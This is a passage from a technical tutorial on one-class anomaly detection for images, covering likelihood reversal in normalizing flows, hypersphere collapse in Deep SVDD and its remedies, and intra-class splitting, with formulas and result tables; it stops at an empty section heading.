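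Trucks and frogs are easier for detectors than cats and birds, apparently because their pictures share layouts or colours rather than because the detectors recognise the objects. Ruff and colleagues looked at the images that kernel density estimation rated as most normal. Most truck pictures have a street in the lower half and sky in the upper half, and frog and deer pictures have similar colours overall. A detector that relies on the street-and-sky layout would presumably also accept a car on a street and reject a truck photographed indoors.

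Experiments by Schlachter and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions is not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. When they reduced each image to its first 64 principal components, the OC-SVM's balanced accuracy rose by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, to 57.1%. It fell by 0.6 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 9 points on MNIST. If dilution explained most of the failure on photographs, removing 98% of the dimensions should have helped more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the information that separates a cat from a dog may lie in the components they dropped. Histograms of edge directions, a hand-designed alternative, did worse than pixels on all three datasets, with 53.8% on CIFAR-10.

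### Why a density model of the pixels does not solve this

Kernel density estimation is inaccurate in high dimensions. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new images like those in the training set, fit image data much better, so many researchers expected the densities they estimate to be good anomaly scores.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network *f* that maps each image to a vector of the same length, and its training pushes these vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an image *x* is then

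$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p_z$ is the Gaussian density and the last term, the volume term, measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-density (in base 2) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower values mean higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and then measured the density it gave to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so over the 3,072 values in an image, the house numbers had an average log-density about 3,300 bits higher than the CIFAR-10 test images. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST showed the same reversal, with 2.958 bits per dimension for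 clothing and 1.833 for handwritten digits. The reversal also appeared in two other kinds of generative model, the variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the gap. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher density throughout.

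The volume term seemed at first to be the cause, since it was much higher for house numbers. But the reversal persisted when Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt Glow so that this term was the same for every image. They then approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around the average image. If the two datasets have the same mean, the expected difference in log-density is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\frac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\},$$

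where $p^*$ is the normal data, *q* the other dataset, $x_0$ their common mean, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ the covariances. For the constant-volume version of Glow, the second derivatives are negative, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher density. House numbers do vary less than CIFAR-10 images in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first, for example), and their mean is nearly the same. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10. As a check, they moved the pixel values of images closer to mid-grey, which reduces the variance, and the density went up. Images of a single constant colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

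They call the quadratic approximation crude, and the prediction holds strictly only for the constant-volume model. Still, the house numbers lie closer to the centre of the normal data than the normal images do, much as the damaged cables lay between the good ones under map A. This effect can be strong. If the features are independent Gaussians, and abnormal inputs have the same mean as normal ones but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, their average squared distance from the centre in 3,072 dimensions is 2,488, against 3,072 for normal inputs. The difference is more than seven times the standard deviation of the squared distance among normal inputs, so the abnormal inputs lie much nearer to the centre, where the density is highest.

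### Corrections to the likelihood

In the same Gaussian example, almost all normal inputs lie in a thin shell away from the centre, because there is so much more volume farther out. One can therefore reject inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) turns this into a test that compares the average likelihood of a small batch of inputs with the average on the training data. The test can't detect anomalous inputs when the two averages are the same. With Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than that of new face images. The test therefore could not reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting faces.

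*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other corrections, including a ratio of two likelihoods and an adjustment for the complexity of the input. The complexity adjustment addresses the high densities that smooth, simple images get. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that the reversal is especially strong when the training images are more complex than the abnormal ones. It also reports that partly trained models usually detect abnormal inputs better than fully trained ones.

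Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives it as the reason generative models do worse than dedicated discriminative detectors. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, call the likelihoods "notoriously unreliable" and instead use the flow to map an image to its noise vector, then test whether that vector looks like a draw from the Gaussian. Abnormal images produce highly atypical vectors, in ways that the likelihood misses. The method works on single images, needs no abnormal data, and showed no bias towards simple images in their benchmarks.

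A better fit to the normal data does not necessarily improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows this on features from a network trained to classify the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The experiment starts with Gaussian distributions fitted to these features and gradually replaces their covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to the normal data gets worse at each step, and detection gets better.

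The reversal is much rarer outside pixel space. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested normalizing flows on 47 tabular datasets and on 10 datasets of features extracted from images and text by other networks. They found that the reversal was consistently rare in tabular data and that the flows' likelihoods were competitive with 13 other methods. In *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier experience with images, where flows trained on pixels learn generic low-level regularities and training them on deep features markedly improves detection. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) note that generative models on raw inputs can give high density to background pixels. Detectors that use a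 density instead of a distance therefore still need good features.

### Checks that need only normal images

A developer can partly check pixels, or any other candidate features, without abnormal images. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling typical inputs and checking that their near and far neighbours are clearly separated. For one-class classification, the developer can hold back some normal images and compute the distance from each to all the training images. *CFOF* (2019) gives the usual measure of concentration, the spread of the distances divided by their magnitude. If the nearest training image is almost as far away as the median one, a fault confined to a few features will probably go unnoticed. Concentrated distances are only a warning, however. In the example where every feature shifts by half a standard deviation, the normal distances are just as concentrated, but the AUROC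 is almost 100%.

The same distances can reveal sensitivity to irrelevant changes. The developer slightly brightens a held-out image, or shifts it by a pixel or two, and measures the distance between the features of the original and the altered version. If this distance is similar to the distance between two different normal images, lighting and position account for much of what the detector measures. This check covers only the changes the developer thinks of.

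Looking at a held-back image next to its five nearest training images takes a few minutes and can be more informative than the numbers. If a red truck's neighbours all show the same strip of grey road but different trucks, the distance follows the layout. Counting how often each training image appears as a neighbour also helps. In high dimensions, a few images (called hubs) can be neighbours of many others, while some ordinary images are far from almost everything, so a nearest-neighbour rule treats them as anomalies. Neither check shows how the distance responds to a fault that no normal image contains.

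Estimating the intrinsic dimension helps to judge how much dilution to expect. A quick estimate is $2/s^2$, where *s* is the relative spread of the squared distances. This is the effective dimension if the features are Gaussian. A spread of 40% gives about 12, and a spread of 2.6% gives about 3,000. Another common method is to count the principal components that preserve 95% of the variance. The two estimates can differ widely because many small components may add up to a sizeable share of the variance. Ruff and colleagues note that the intrinsic dimension is often difficult to estimate.

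Even with an exact value, the developer could not predict which faults the detector will find. In the example with ten large components, the AUROC was 98% for a fault in one direction and 50% for an equally large fault in another, yet the normal data look the same in both cases, as they do for maps A and C.

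## Training features for closeness without collapse

When pixels are poor features, a developer can train a network to place the normal images near one another. But the network can do this perfectly by mapping every input to the same point, as in the chair example, where zero weights gave compact but useless features. Several methods make this collapse less likely, but a network that avoids it can still lack dispersion.

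### Deep SVDD

Ruff and colleagues built Deep SVDD by keeping SVDD's sphere and replacing the kernel's fixed mapping with a neural network. On CIFAR-10, the network has three convolution layers and turns an image *x* into 128 numbers, written $\phi(x;W)$, where *W* is the network's weights.

1. Train an autoencoder on the normal images for 350 epochs (passes through the training set) and keep its encoder.
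2. Run normal images through the encoder once and fix the centre *c* at the mean of the outputs.
3. Train the encoder for another 250 epochs to bring its outputs closer to *c*, without moving *c*.
4. Score a new input by its squared distance from the centre, $s(x)=\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$.

The third step can use either of two objectives. The one-class objective is the mean squared distance to the centre plus a small penalty on large weights:

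$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\|W^l\|_F^2.$$

Here $\|W^l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer *l*, and $\lambda$ is one millionth in the experiments. The soft-boundary objective adds a radius *R* and charges only for images outside the sphere, whose squared distance $s(x_i)$ from the centre exceeds $R^2$:

$$\min_{R,W}\ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\ s(x_i)-R^2\big)+\text{weight penalty}.$$

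Training alternates between updating the weights for five epochs and choosing a new value for *R*. The parameter $\nu$ works as it does in the OC-SVM. If $n_{\text{out}}$ images lie outside the sphere, the terms that contain *R* sum to $(1-n_{\text{out}}/(\nu n))R^2$, so a smaller radius lowers the loss as long as fewer than $\nu n$ images are outside. With 5,000 images and $\nu=0.1$, the sphere shrinks until close to 500 of them are outside.

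Deep SVDD stores only the weights and the centre, whereas a kernel method has to store its support vectors. The computation needed to train Deep SVDD grows in proportion to the number of images.

### How the network collapses

Apart from the weight penalty, both objectives are lowest when the network maps every normal image exactly to *c*. A network that outputs *c* for every input achieves this, but its anomaly score is always zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that several ordinary design choices allow it.

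If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output $c_0$ for every input. If training can move the centre $c$ as well as the weights, it can bring the loss to zero, weight penalty included, by setting all the weights to zero and $c=c_0$. A fixed centre has the same problem if it equals $c_0$. In a network that has no bias terms and uses the common ReLU activation, which turns negative numbers into zero, $c_0$ is the origin.

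Bias terms allow collapse even when the centre *c* is fixed somewhere else. A layer computes $\sigma(Wz+b)$, where *z* is its input, *b* the bias and $\sigma$ the activation function. With $W=0$ the output is $\sigma(b)$ for every input, and training can set *b* and the later layers so that the final output is *c*. In the cable example, suppose the network is a single ReLU unit, $\max(0,\,w_1u+w_2v+b)$, and the centre is 2. Setting $w_1=w_2=0$ and $b=2$ maps every cable to 2, including the damaged ones.

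A unit with a bounded activation function can act as a bias. The sigmoid function, for example, never exceeds 1. If one of its input features is at least 0.1 for all images, a weight of 100 on that feature gives an output above 0.9999 for every image, and the next layer can use this near-constant 1 as a bias. ReLU is bounded only below, at zero, and a constant zero is useless as a bias.

The resulting design rules are to fix the centre away from the zero-weight output, remove all bias terms and use unbounded activation functions. Ruff and colleagues follow these rules and use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.1.

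A network that follows these rules can still collapse. If a pixel has the same non-zero value in every normal image, the next layer can multiply it by a weight to recreate a bias. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, trained Deep SVDD at three learning rates. The standard version, which follows the rules, collapsed at the two higher rates.

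### A falling loss proves nothing by itself

Full collapse is easy to notice because all the scores become equal, but partial shrinkage is harder to notice because it lowers the loss without changing the ranking. Map C gave the good cables a mean squared distance of 0.17 from their centre. Multiplying all its features by 0.1 reduces this loss to 0.0017, but it also reduces the damaged cables' distance from 3.01 to 0.301. The order of the five cables is unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 100%. Map A starts with the same loss, and its AUROC stays at 33% after the same rescaling.

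Because the centre *c* is fixed, a Deep SVDD network can't reduce its loss just by scaling its outputs, but pulling all outputs towards *c* has nearly the same effect. The closeness loss of intra-class splitting also falls when all features shrink.

The loss can even approach zero while the ranking is backwards. Abu Zaid and colleagues construct an example in which the normal data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in *d* > 2 dimensions. Their map sends each input *x* to a distance of $1/(\alpha\|x\|)$ from the centre, so the Deep SVDD loss without the weight penalty is

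$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha^2\|x\|^2}\right]=\frac{1}{\alpha^2(d-2)}.$$

Increasing $\alpha$ makes this arbitrarily small. But the inputs farthest from the normal data always end up nearest to the centre, so the detector rates them as the most normal.

A developer can check for shrinkage by measuring the distances of unrelated images and held-back normal images before and after training. If both sets of distances fall by the same factor, training has only changed the scale. If the distances of the normal images fall much more, the network has learned something about the difference between the two sets, at least for that kind of unrelated image.

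### Results on digits and photographs

The table shows the AUROC in percent from the Deep SVDD experiments, averaged over the ten choices of normal class.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM on pixels | 91.3 | 64.8 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 89.7 | 59.4 |
| Deep SVDD, soft boundary | 93.5 | 63.3 |
| Deep SVDD, one-class | 94.8 | 64.8 |

One-class Deep SVDD beat the OC-SVM on eight of the ten digits, tied on the digit 4 and lost narrowly on 0. On CIFAR-10 the two had the same average, even though the OC-SVM had a tuning advantage. Deep SVDD was ahead on seven classes, by at most 4.7 points, and behind on deer, frogs and trucks. Images within each of those three classes share colours and layouts, which pixel distance already captures. The soft-boundary version did slightly worse, even though Ruff and colleagues reported the better of its results for two values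 of $\nu$. They suggest that leaving some images outside the sphere does not help when the training set contains no anomalies.

Chong and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other images. On the one-versus-rest test with CIFAR-10, an OC-SVM on the unchanged pretrained features had an AUROC of 75.3%, compared with 67.9% after Deep SVDD training. In a second test, all ten classes were normal and the abnormal images were the same photographs with random coloured strokes drawn on them. There the OC-SVM scored 66.7% and Deep SVDD 85.7%. Closeness training therefore hurt detection when the abnormal images showed other objects, but helped when they were damaged normal images.

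### Penalties on collapse

One remedy is to keep the autoencoder's decoder during the closeness training and add the reconstruction error to the loss. If the encoder maps every image to the same point, the decoder can only produce one picture, and the reconstruction error is at least as large as the variance of the normal images. The added term therefore penalizes total collapse, but it doesn't prevent shrinkage, because the decoder can multiply the features by 10 after the encoder has multiplied them by 0.1. The decoder also forces the features to record position and lighting, which works against closeness, so the developer has to choose how to weight the two terms.

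Evidence for this remedy is mixed. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien, 2025) compared several detectors on handwritten digits, with 3 as normal and 8 as abnormal. The training images were clean, blurred or shifted, and the test images had different corruptions, such as stripes, so the detectors also had to cope with changes that did not matter. Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 51% with or without a reconstruction term. A version built on a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the compressed vector, reached 59%. The reconstruction error of a plain autoencoder gave 56%.

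Yamaç and colleagues report somewhat better results for a related method, targeted collapse, which adds the length of the feature vector to an autoencoder's loss and to its anomaly score. Adding this term raised AUROC from 94.7% to 98.4% on MNIST, from 91.6% to 93.2% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 69.0% to 69.6% on CIFAR-10. It did not help on medical records of heart arrhythmia.

Chong and colleagues tried two penalties that work without a decoder and allow bias terms again. The noise penalty gives each image a set of random binary labels, redrawn at each training step, which a linear layer on top of the features has to predict. Because the labels are unpredictable, the lowest expected loss is log 2, reached by predicting 50% for every label. A collapsed network can reach that loss too, so the penalty doesn't give collapse a higher loss on average. It probably works by disturbing the features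 at each step.

The variance version is a direct charge for features that are too similar. For a batch of images it adds

$$\max\{0,\ d_t-\text{average variance of the features in the batch}\}$$

to the loss. The threshold $d_t$ starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of 10 every three epochs. By the end of a 30-epoch run it is about $10^{-10}$, so the penalty for collapse has practically vanished. Chong and colleagues found that a small constant threshold did prevent collapse at high learning rates, but it could severely hinder the learning of features.

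| Test (AUROC, %) | Standard Deep SVDD | With noise penalty | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-versus-rest | 67.9 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10, strokes | 85.7 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| Everyday photographs, thick strokes | 70.2 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| Paintings, thick strokes | 84.0 | 84.2 | 78.5 |

Some of the gains on strokes are large, but the one-versus-rest result hardly changes. Both versions still collapsed at the two higher learning rates. Chong and colleagues picked the best epoch of each run on a validation set that contained abnormal images. A developer with only normal images would have to guess when to stop training.

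Another idea is to replace the ball with a shell, the space between two spheres with the same centre, and to penalise normal features that fall inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. This penalises mapping every input to the centre, but not mapping every input to a single point within the shell, so a shell alone does not prevent collapse.

The shell is more useful at the scoring stage, because Gaussian features already place almost all normal inputs in such a shell. Scoring with a ball treats an abnormal input at the centre as the most normal input possible, whereas scoring with the shell excludes it.

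### Training the encoder against an OC-SVM

Deep SVDD pulls every normal image towards the centre, including images that any sensible boundary would already accept. Pinon and colleagues charge only for images that fall outside a boundary, and they recompute the boundary at each step. They encode a batch of normal images, fit an exact OC-SVM to half of the feature vectors, and check whether the other half falls inside. The loss for a batch of *n* images is

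$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i>n/2}\max\Big(0,\ \rho-\sum_{j\le n/2}\alpha_j\,k(z_j,z_i)\Big),$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction of image $x_i$, $z_i$ its feature vector, and $\alpha_j$ and $\rho$ come from the OC-SVM. The split into halves matters because an OC-SVM accepts most of the points it was fitted to, so those points would produce almost no penalty.

Training can reduce the second sum by moving the rejected image inside the boundary, which makes the features more compact, or by moving the images that define the boundary so that the boundary expands. Pinon and colleagues give each effect its own weight. The best schedule used only expansion for the first half of training and then weighted both equally. In a run with five epochs of expansion followed by five of compaction, the average distance between feature vectors rose and then fell.

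Collapse would still bring the boundary term to zero, because identical feature vectors all lie exactly on the boundary. The reconstruction error guards against this, and the boundary term does not pull on images already inside the boundary, which also helps. On the test with the digits 3 and 8, the method reached an AUROC of 59%, level with the variational version of Deep SVDD. That is low in absolute terms, and Pinon and colleagues had tuned all the methods on a validation set that included 8s.

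Their brain-scan test is closer to a real application. They trained on four-fifths of a set of 75 scans from healthy people with an average age of 38. The test set had 60 patients with small vessel disease and 60 healthy people of similar age, around 70 on average. The patients' lesions are hardly visible in the type of scan used. The encoder worked on patches of 15 × 15 pixels, and each location in the brain had its own OC-SVM.

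The table gives three scores in percent. The last, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more informative than AUROC when very few points are abnormal. Random guessing would score 0.7% on it.

| Detector | Patients against healthy people, AUROC | Locating lesions, AUROC | Locating lesions, precision-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 98 | 39 | 0.5 |
| Compressed codes with a transformer | 95 | 53 | 0.8 |
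| Diffusion model | 87 | 84 | 5.5 |
| OC-SVM on a separately trained encoder | 99 | 63 | 1.8 |
| Encoder trained against an OC-SVM | 91 | 61 | 6.6 |

Training the encoder against the OC-SVM gave the best precision-recall score for locating lesions, more than three times that of the separately trained encoder, though its lead over the diffusion model was not statistically significant. The separately trained encoder was better at telling patients from healthy people, and the diffusion model had a much higher AUROC for locating lesions. The diffusion model was also better at locating brain tumours in another set of patients, with an AUROC of 86% against 60%.

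The autoencoder's results show why a score for whole patients can mislead. It separated patients from healthy people almost perfectly but did worse than chance at finding the lesions. Pinon and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up other differences between the two groups, which came from different datasets.

### Flows with a constant volume term

A normalizing flow is invertible, so it can't map two inputs to the same point. Abu Zaid and colleagues show that when the volume term in the flow's training objective is held constant across inputs, maximum-likelihood training becomes Deep SVDD with a built-in penalty on collapse.

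Let $\phi$ be a flow in *d* dimensions, and let $|\det J|$ be the factor by which it stretches volume. In what they call a uniformly scaling flow, this factor depends on the weights but not on the input. Choose a Gaussian distribution with centre *c* and variance ½ in each direction as the target for the outputs. Its density at a point *z* is

$$p_B(z)=\pi^{-d/2}\exp(-\|z-c\|^2).$$

The density of an input is the density of its output times the volume factor, so its negative logarithm is

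$$-\log p(x)=\|\phi(x)-c\|^2-\log|\det J|+\frac{d}{2}\log\pi.$$

The last term is constant. Averaging over the normal examples, maximum-likelihood training therefore minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2-\log|\det J|.$$

The first part is the Deep SVDD loss, and the log-determinant takes the place of the penalty on large weights.

Shrinking all outputs towards *c* by a factor *s* < 1 changes the mean squared distance from *D* to $s^2D$ and multiplies the volume factor by $s^d$. The loss becomes $s^2D-d\log s$ plus a constant, so it goes to infinity as *s* goes to zero. It is lowest when the mean squared distance equals $d/2$, which is 64 for 128 dimensions. Shrinking the features tenfold from there would lower the distance term by about 63 but raise the volume term by about 295, so the rescaling that trivially lowers the Deep SVDD loss would raise this one.

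The volume term also lowers the loss when the flow stretches the data. In the cable example, every good cable has *v* = 0, so the flow can keep lowering the loss by multiplying *v* by ever larger numbers, without increasing the distances of the good cables. This stretching would help to detect damage because it moves the damaged cables away, but in practice it can make the determinant explode and training fail. Abu Zaid and colleagues limit the stretching with a prior that favours moderate determinants.

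With a constant volume factor, a larger distance from the centre always means a lower estimated density, so the two cannot rank points in opposite orders as they did in the earlier example. Abu Zaid and colleagues checked this on artificial data from two Gaussian clusters. Greater distance from the centre consistently meant lower true density in up to 128 dimensions, while Deep SVDD showed no consistent relation.

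A faithful density does not guarantee dispersion. Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt Glow with a constant volume term, which makes it a uniformly scaling flow, and it still gave images of house numbers a higher density than its CIFAR-10 training photographs. A flow also needs as many outputs as inputs, so it can't discard irrelevant variation such as the position of a cable.

For their industrial tests, Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore applied flows to features from pretrained networks. They took three existing detectors, replaced the flow in each with a uniformly scaling one, and kept the settings unchanged. The table gives the image-level AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. VisA is a second public collection of industrial photographs.

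| Detector | MVTec AD, original flow | MVTec AD, constant volume | VisA, original flow | VisA, constant volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 91.3 ± 1.5 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 88.0 ± 1.7 | 87.7 ± 0.6 |
| U-Flow | 92.7 ± 4.6 | 94.5 ± 0.6 | 84.6 ± 6.7 | 85.6 ± 0.6 |
| CFlow | 72.5 ± 12.8 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 82.5 ± 8.3 | 88.4 ± 0.9 |

The change made results much more stable from run to run and raised the average most where the original flow had been erratic. Scores on individual products could still drop, as when FastFlow fell from 96.5% to 84.9% on VisA's candle images. The experiment compares two kinds of flow, neither of which can collapse, so it does not measure how the volume term performs against the other remedies.

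### When compact features draw abnormal inputs closer

All these remedies assume that closeness is worth having if the network can avoid collapse. Yamaç and colleagues question part of that assumption in their September 2026 study of detectors that use reconstruction error. They treat normal data as a set of thin surfaces, one for each kind of normal input. An ideal autoencoder moves every input to the nearest point on one of these surfaces, so normal inputs barely move and abnormal inputs end up looking normal. They predict that as a network approaches this ideal, the normal groups become tighter and better separated from one another, while abnormal inputs move closer to them.

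In the cable example, the good cables lie on the line *v* = 0, and the nearest point on that line to a damaged cable at (4, 3) is (4, 0). Moving every cable to the line and rescaling gives map A, which puts the damaged cables among the good ones, so a detector that measures distances in map A fails. Measuring how far each cable moved to the line instead gives 0 for the good cables and 3 for the damaged ones, which separates them perfectly.

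To test the prediction, Yamaç and colleagues treated several MNIST digits as normal and the rest as abnormal. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each image to nine numbers, froze it, and trained a second encoder and decoder on those numbers. The loss includes a "pull" towards the original normal image and a "push" away from an altered copy of it. They compared the nine numbers before and after the second network by measuring each normal group's radius (the average distance from its centre) and the median distance from abnormal digits to the nearest group's centre. The table shows the runs without masking or a sparsity penalty, which are optional additions.

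| Normal digits | Radius of normal groups | Distance of abnormal digits | Distance relative to radius | Detection AUROC, first to second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 7 | −10.0% | −12.4% | −2.2% | 89.7% to 90.9% |
| 2, 3, 6, 9 | −8.7% | −15.3% | −7.2% | 84.2% to 85.0% |
| 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 | −7.9% | −11.7% | −6.3% | 92.1% to 92.2% |
| 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | −8.0% | −21.0% | −8.8% | 72.2% to 81.6% |

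The normal groups tightened in every case, and the abnormal digits moved closer to them by more than the groups shrank. The relative distance fell by 2% to 13% in all 16 configurations with the push-and-pull loss. Greater closeness thus came with less dispersion, even after correcting for scale.

Detection did not get worse, because the anomaly score was the reconstruction error, which rises when an abnormal digit moves. Detection improved most in the set where the abnormal digits moved the most. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal, the second network often turned a 1 into something like a 7. At a threshold that rejects about 5% of normal images, the error in the final image flagged 12% of the 1s, while the change in the nine numbers flagged 58%.

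The digit 8 is more worrying for a detector that uses only the features. The image error flagged 88% of the 8s, but the change in the nine numbers flagged only 12%. The first encoder had removed most of what distinguished an 8, so the features of an 8 resembled those of a 5. An OC-SVM or Deep SVDD score computed from those features would have little information for telling the two digits apart.

Yamaç and colleagues did not run such a detector, so the loss of detection in feature space is still a prediction. They measured the drift only on MNIST with three or more normal digits, and the changes in relative distance are modest. Their results on heart recordings suggest the opposite, since adding a second network on top of a frozen first one improved a simple classifier of heart conditions on all five tasks, for example from an AUROC of 89.7% to 91.4%. The training recordings were unlabelled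 and probably included abnormal hearts, so training would not have pushed the network to make those look normal.

The study's evidence against closeness is strongest for detectors that discard the input and keep only compact features. The evidence is weaker when closeness is added to reconstruction, where targeted collapse matched or beat the plain autoencoder on all the image benchmarks. A developer who trains for closeness can keep the reconstruction error as a second score, which in the MNIST test caught most of the 8s that the features missed. However, with 4, 5 and 7 as normal, 87% of the 9s passed both tests.

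## Using atypical normal examples in place of abnormal data

Closeness training uses no information about abnormal inputs. Intra-class splitting, which Schlachter and colleagues proposed together with the closeness and dispersion requirements, uses atypical normal examples as a substitute. An autoencoder reconstructs the normal training images, and the tenth with the worst reconstructions are labeled "atypical." Further training keeps their features away from those of the other images.

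The method assumes that most training images show the common characteristics of the class and that, in a suitable feature space, abnormal inputs share more features with the atypical images than with the typical ones. If both assumptions hold, abnormal inputs should end up roughly where training places the atypical images. Schlachter and colleagues write that they "do not make any assumptions about unseen abnormal data", but the second assumption is about such data.

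### Splitting the class and training on both parts

The 2018 version uses 4,000 normal images per task and works in four steps.

1. Train an autoencoder on all 4,000 images with the reconstruction error as the only loss.
2. Compare each image with its reconstruction using structural similarity (SSIM). Label the 10% with the lowest similarity, 400 images, as atypical and the other 3,600 as typical.
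3. Train the network further with four losses, some of which apply only to typical or only to atypical images.
4. Discard the decoder and fit an OC-SVM to the encoder's features.

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For a window of the original *x* and the same window of the reconstruction $\hat x$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,\hat x)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat x}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat x}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat x}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat x}^2+c_2)},$$

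where $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{x\hat x}$ the covariance between the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The image's score is the average over its windows, and identical images score 1.

The four losses in the third step use batches of *B* images. Image $x_j$ has the reconstruction $\hat x_j$ and the feature vector $z_j$, which has *L* entries. The reconstruction loss applies to all images:

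$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\|x_j-\hat x_j\|^2.$$

The closeness loss is the average distance between randomly paired typical images:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\|z_j^{\text{typ}}-z_{i\ne j}^{\text{typ}}\|^2}.$$

The two dispersion losses are negative distances, so minimising them pushes images apart. One applies to pairs of atypical images, and the other to pairs of one atypical and one typical image:

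$$\mathcal L_{\text{disp},1}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\|z_j^{\text{atyp}}-z_{i\ne j}^{\text{atyp}}\|^2},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{disp},2}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\|z_j^{\text{atyp}}-z_j^{\text{typ}}\|^2}.$$

The network minimises the weighted sum

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{disp},1}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{disp},2},$$

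with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.00001$.

If two typical images have features (0, 0) and (0.2, 0), and two atypical ones have features (1, 1) and (−1, 1), then *L* is 2.

- Closeness: the typical images are 0.2 apart, so the loss is $0.2/\sqrt2=0.141$.
- Dispersion among atypical images: they are 2 apart, which gives $-2/\sqrt2=-1.414$.
- Dispersion between the groups: pairing (1, 1) with (0, 0) and (−1, 1) with (0.2, 0) gives distances of 1.414 and 1.562. The loss is minus their average divided by $\sqrt2$, or −1.052.

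After weighting, the dispersion terms add up to −0.000025, which is less than 0.02% of the closeness term. The balance is no better in the real network. Its encoder ends in a sigmoid, so every feature lies between 0 and 1 and no distance in these formulas can exceed 1. The two weighted dispersion terms can therefore together lower the loss by at most 0.00002.

### What closeness alone achieved

Schlachter and colleagues also trained the autoencoder with the closeness loss on all the normal images, without splitting them. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten choices of normal class, with an OC-SVM as the classifier in every row. They set the threshold partly using test images, as in all their 2018 results.

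| Features | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 84.2 | 82.3 | 56.5 |
| Plain autoencoder | 85.2 | 81.5 | 56.9 |
| Autoencoder with closeness loss | 84.7 | 84.8 | 54.6 |
| Intra-class splitting | 91.3 | 87.7 | 60.6 |

The full method did best in all three columns and beat every baseline in 27 of the 30 individual tasks. Schlachter and colleagues also conclude that closeness plays a key role in one-class feature learning. The third row does not fit that conclusion well, because adding the closeness loss helped on Fashion-MNIST, made little difference on MNIST and hurt on CIFAR-10. The methods rank in the same order by AUROC, which on MNIST was 91.9% for the plain autoencoder, 90.0% with the closeness loss and 96.1% with splitting.

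Training for closeness alone was also unstable. With the digit 5 as normal, balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.6 points between runs, compared with 0.7 for the full method. The likely cause is visible in the paper's plot of Fashion-MNIST features, where training for closeness alone leaves normal and abnormal images mixed together in one small region. This is similar to the hypersphere collapse that affects Deep SVDD.

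### Pushing atypical images away, or leaving them alone

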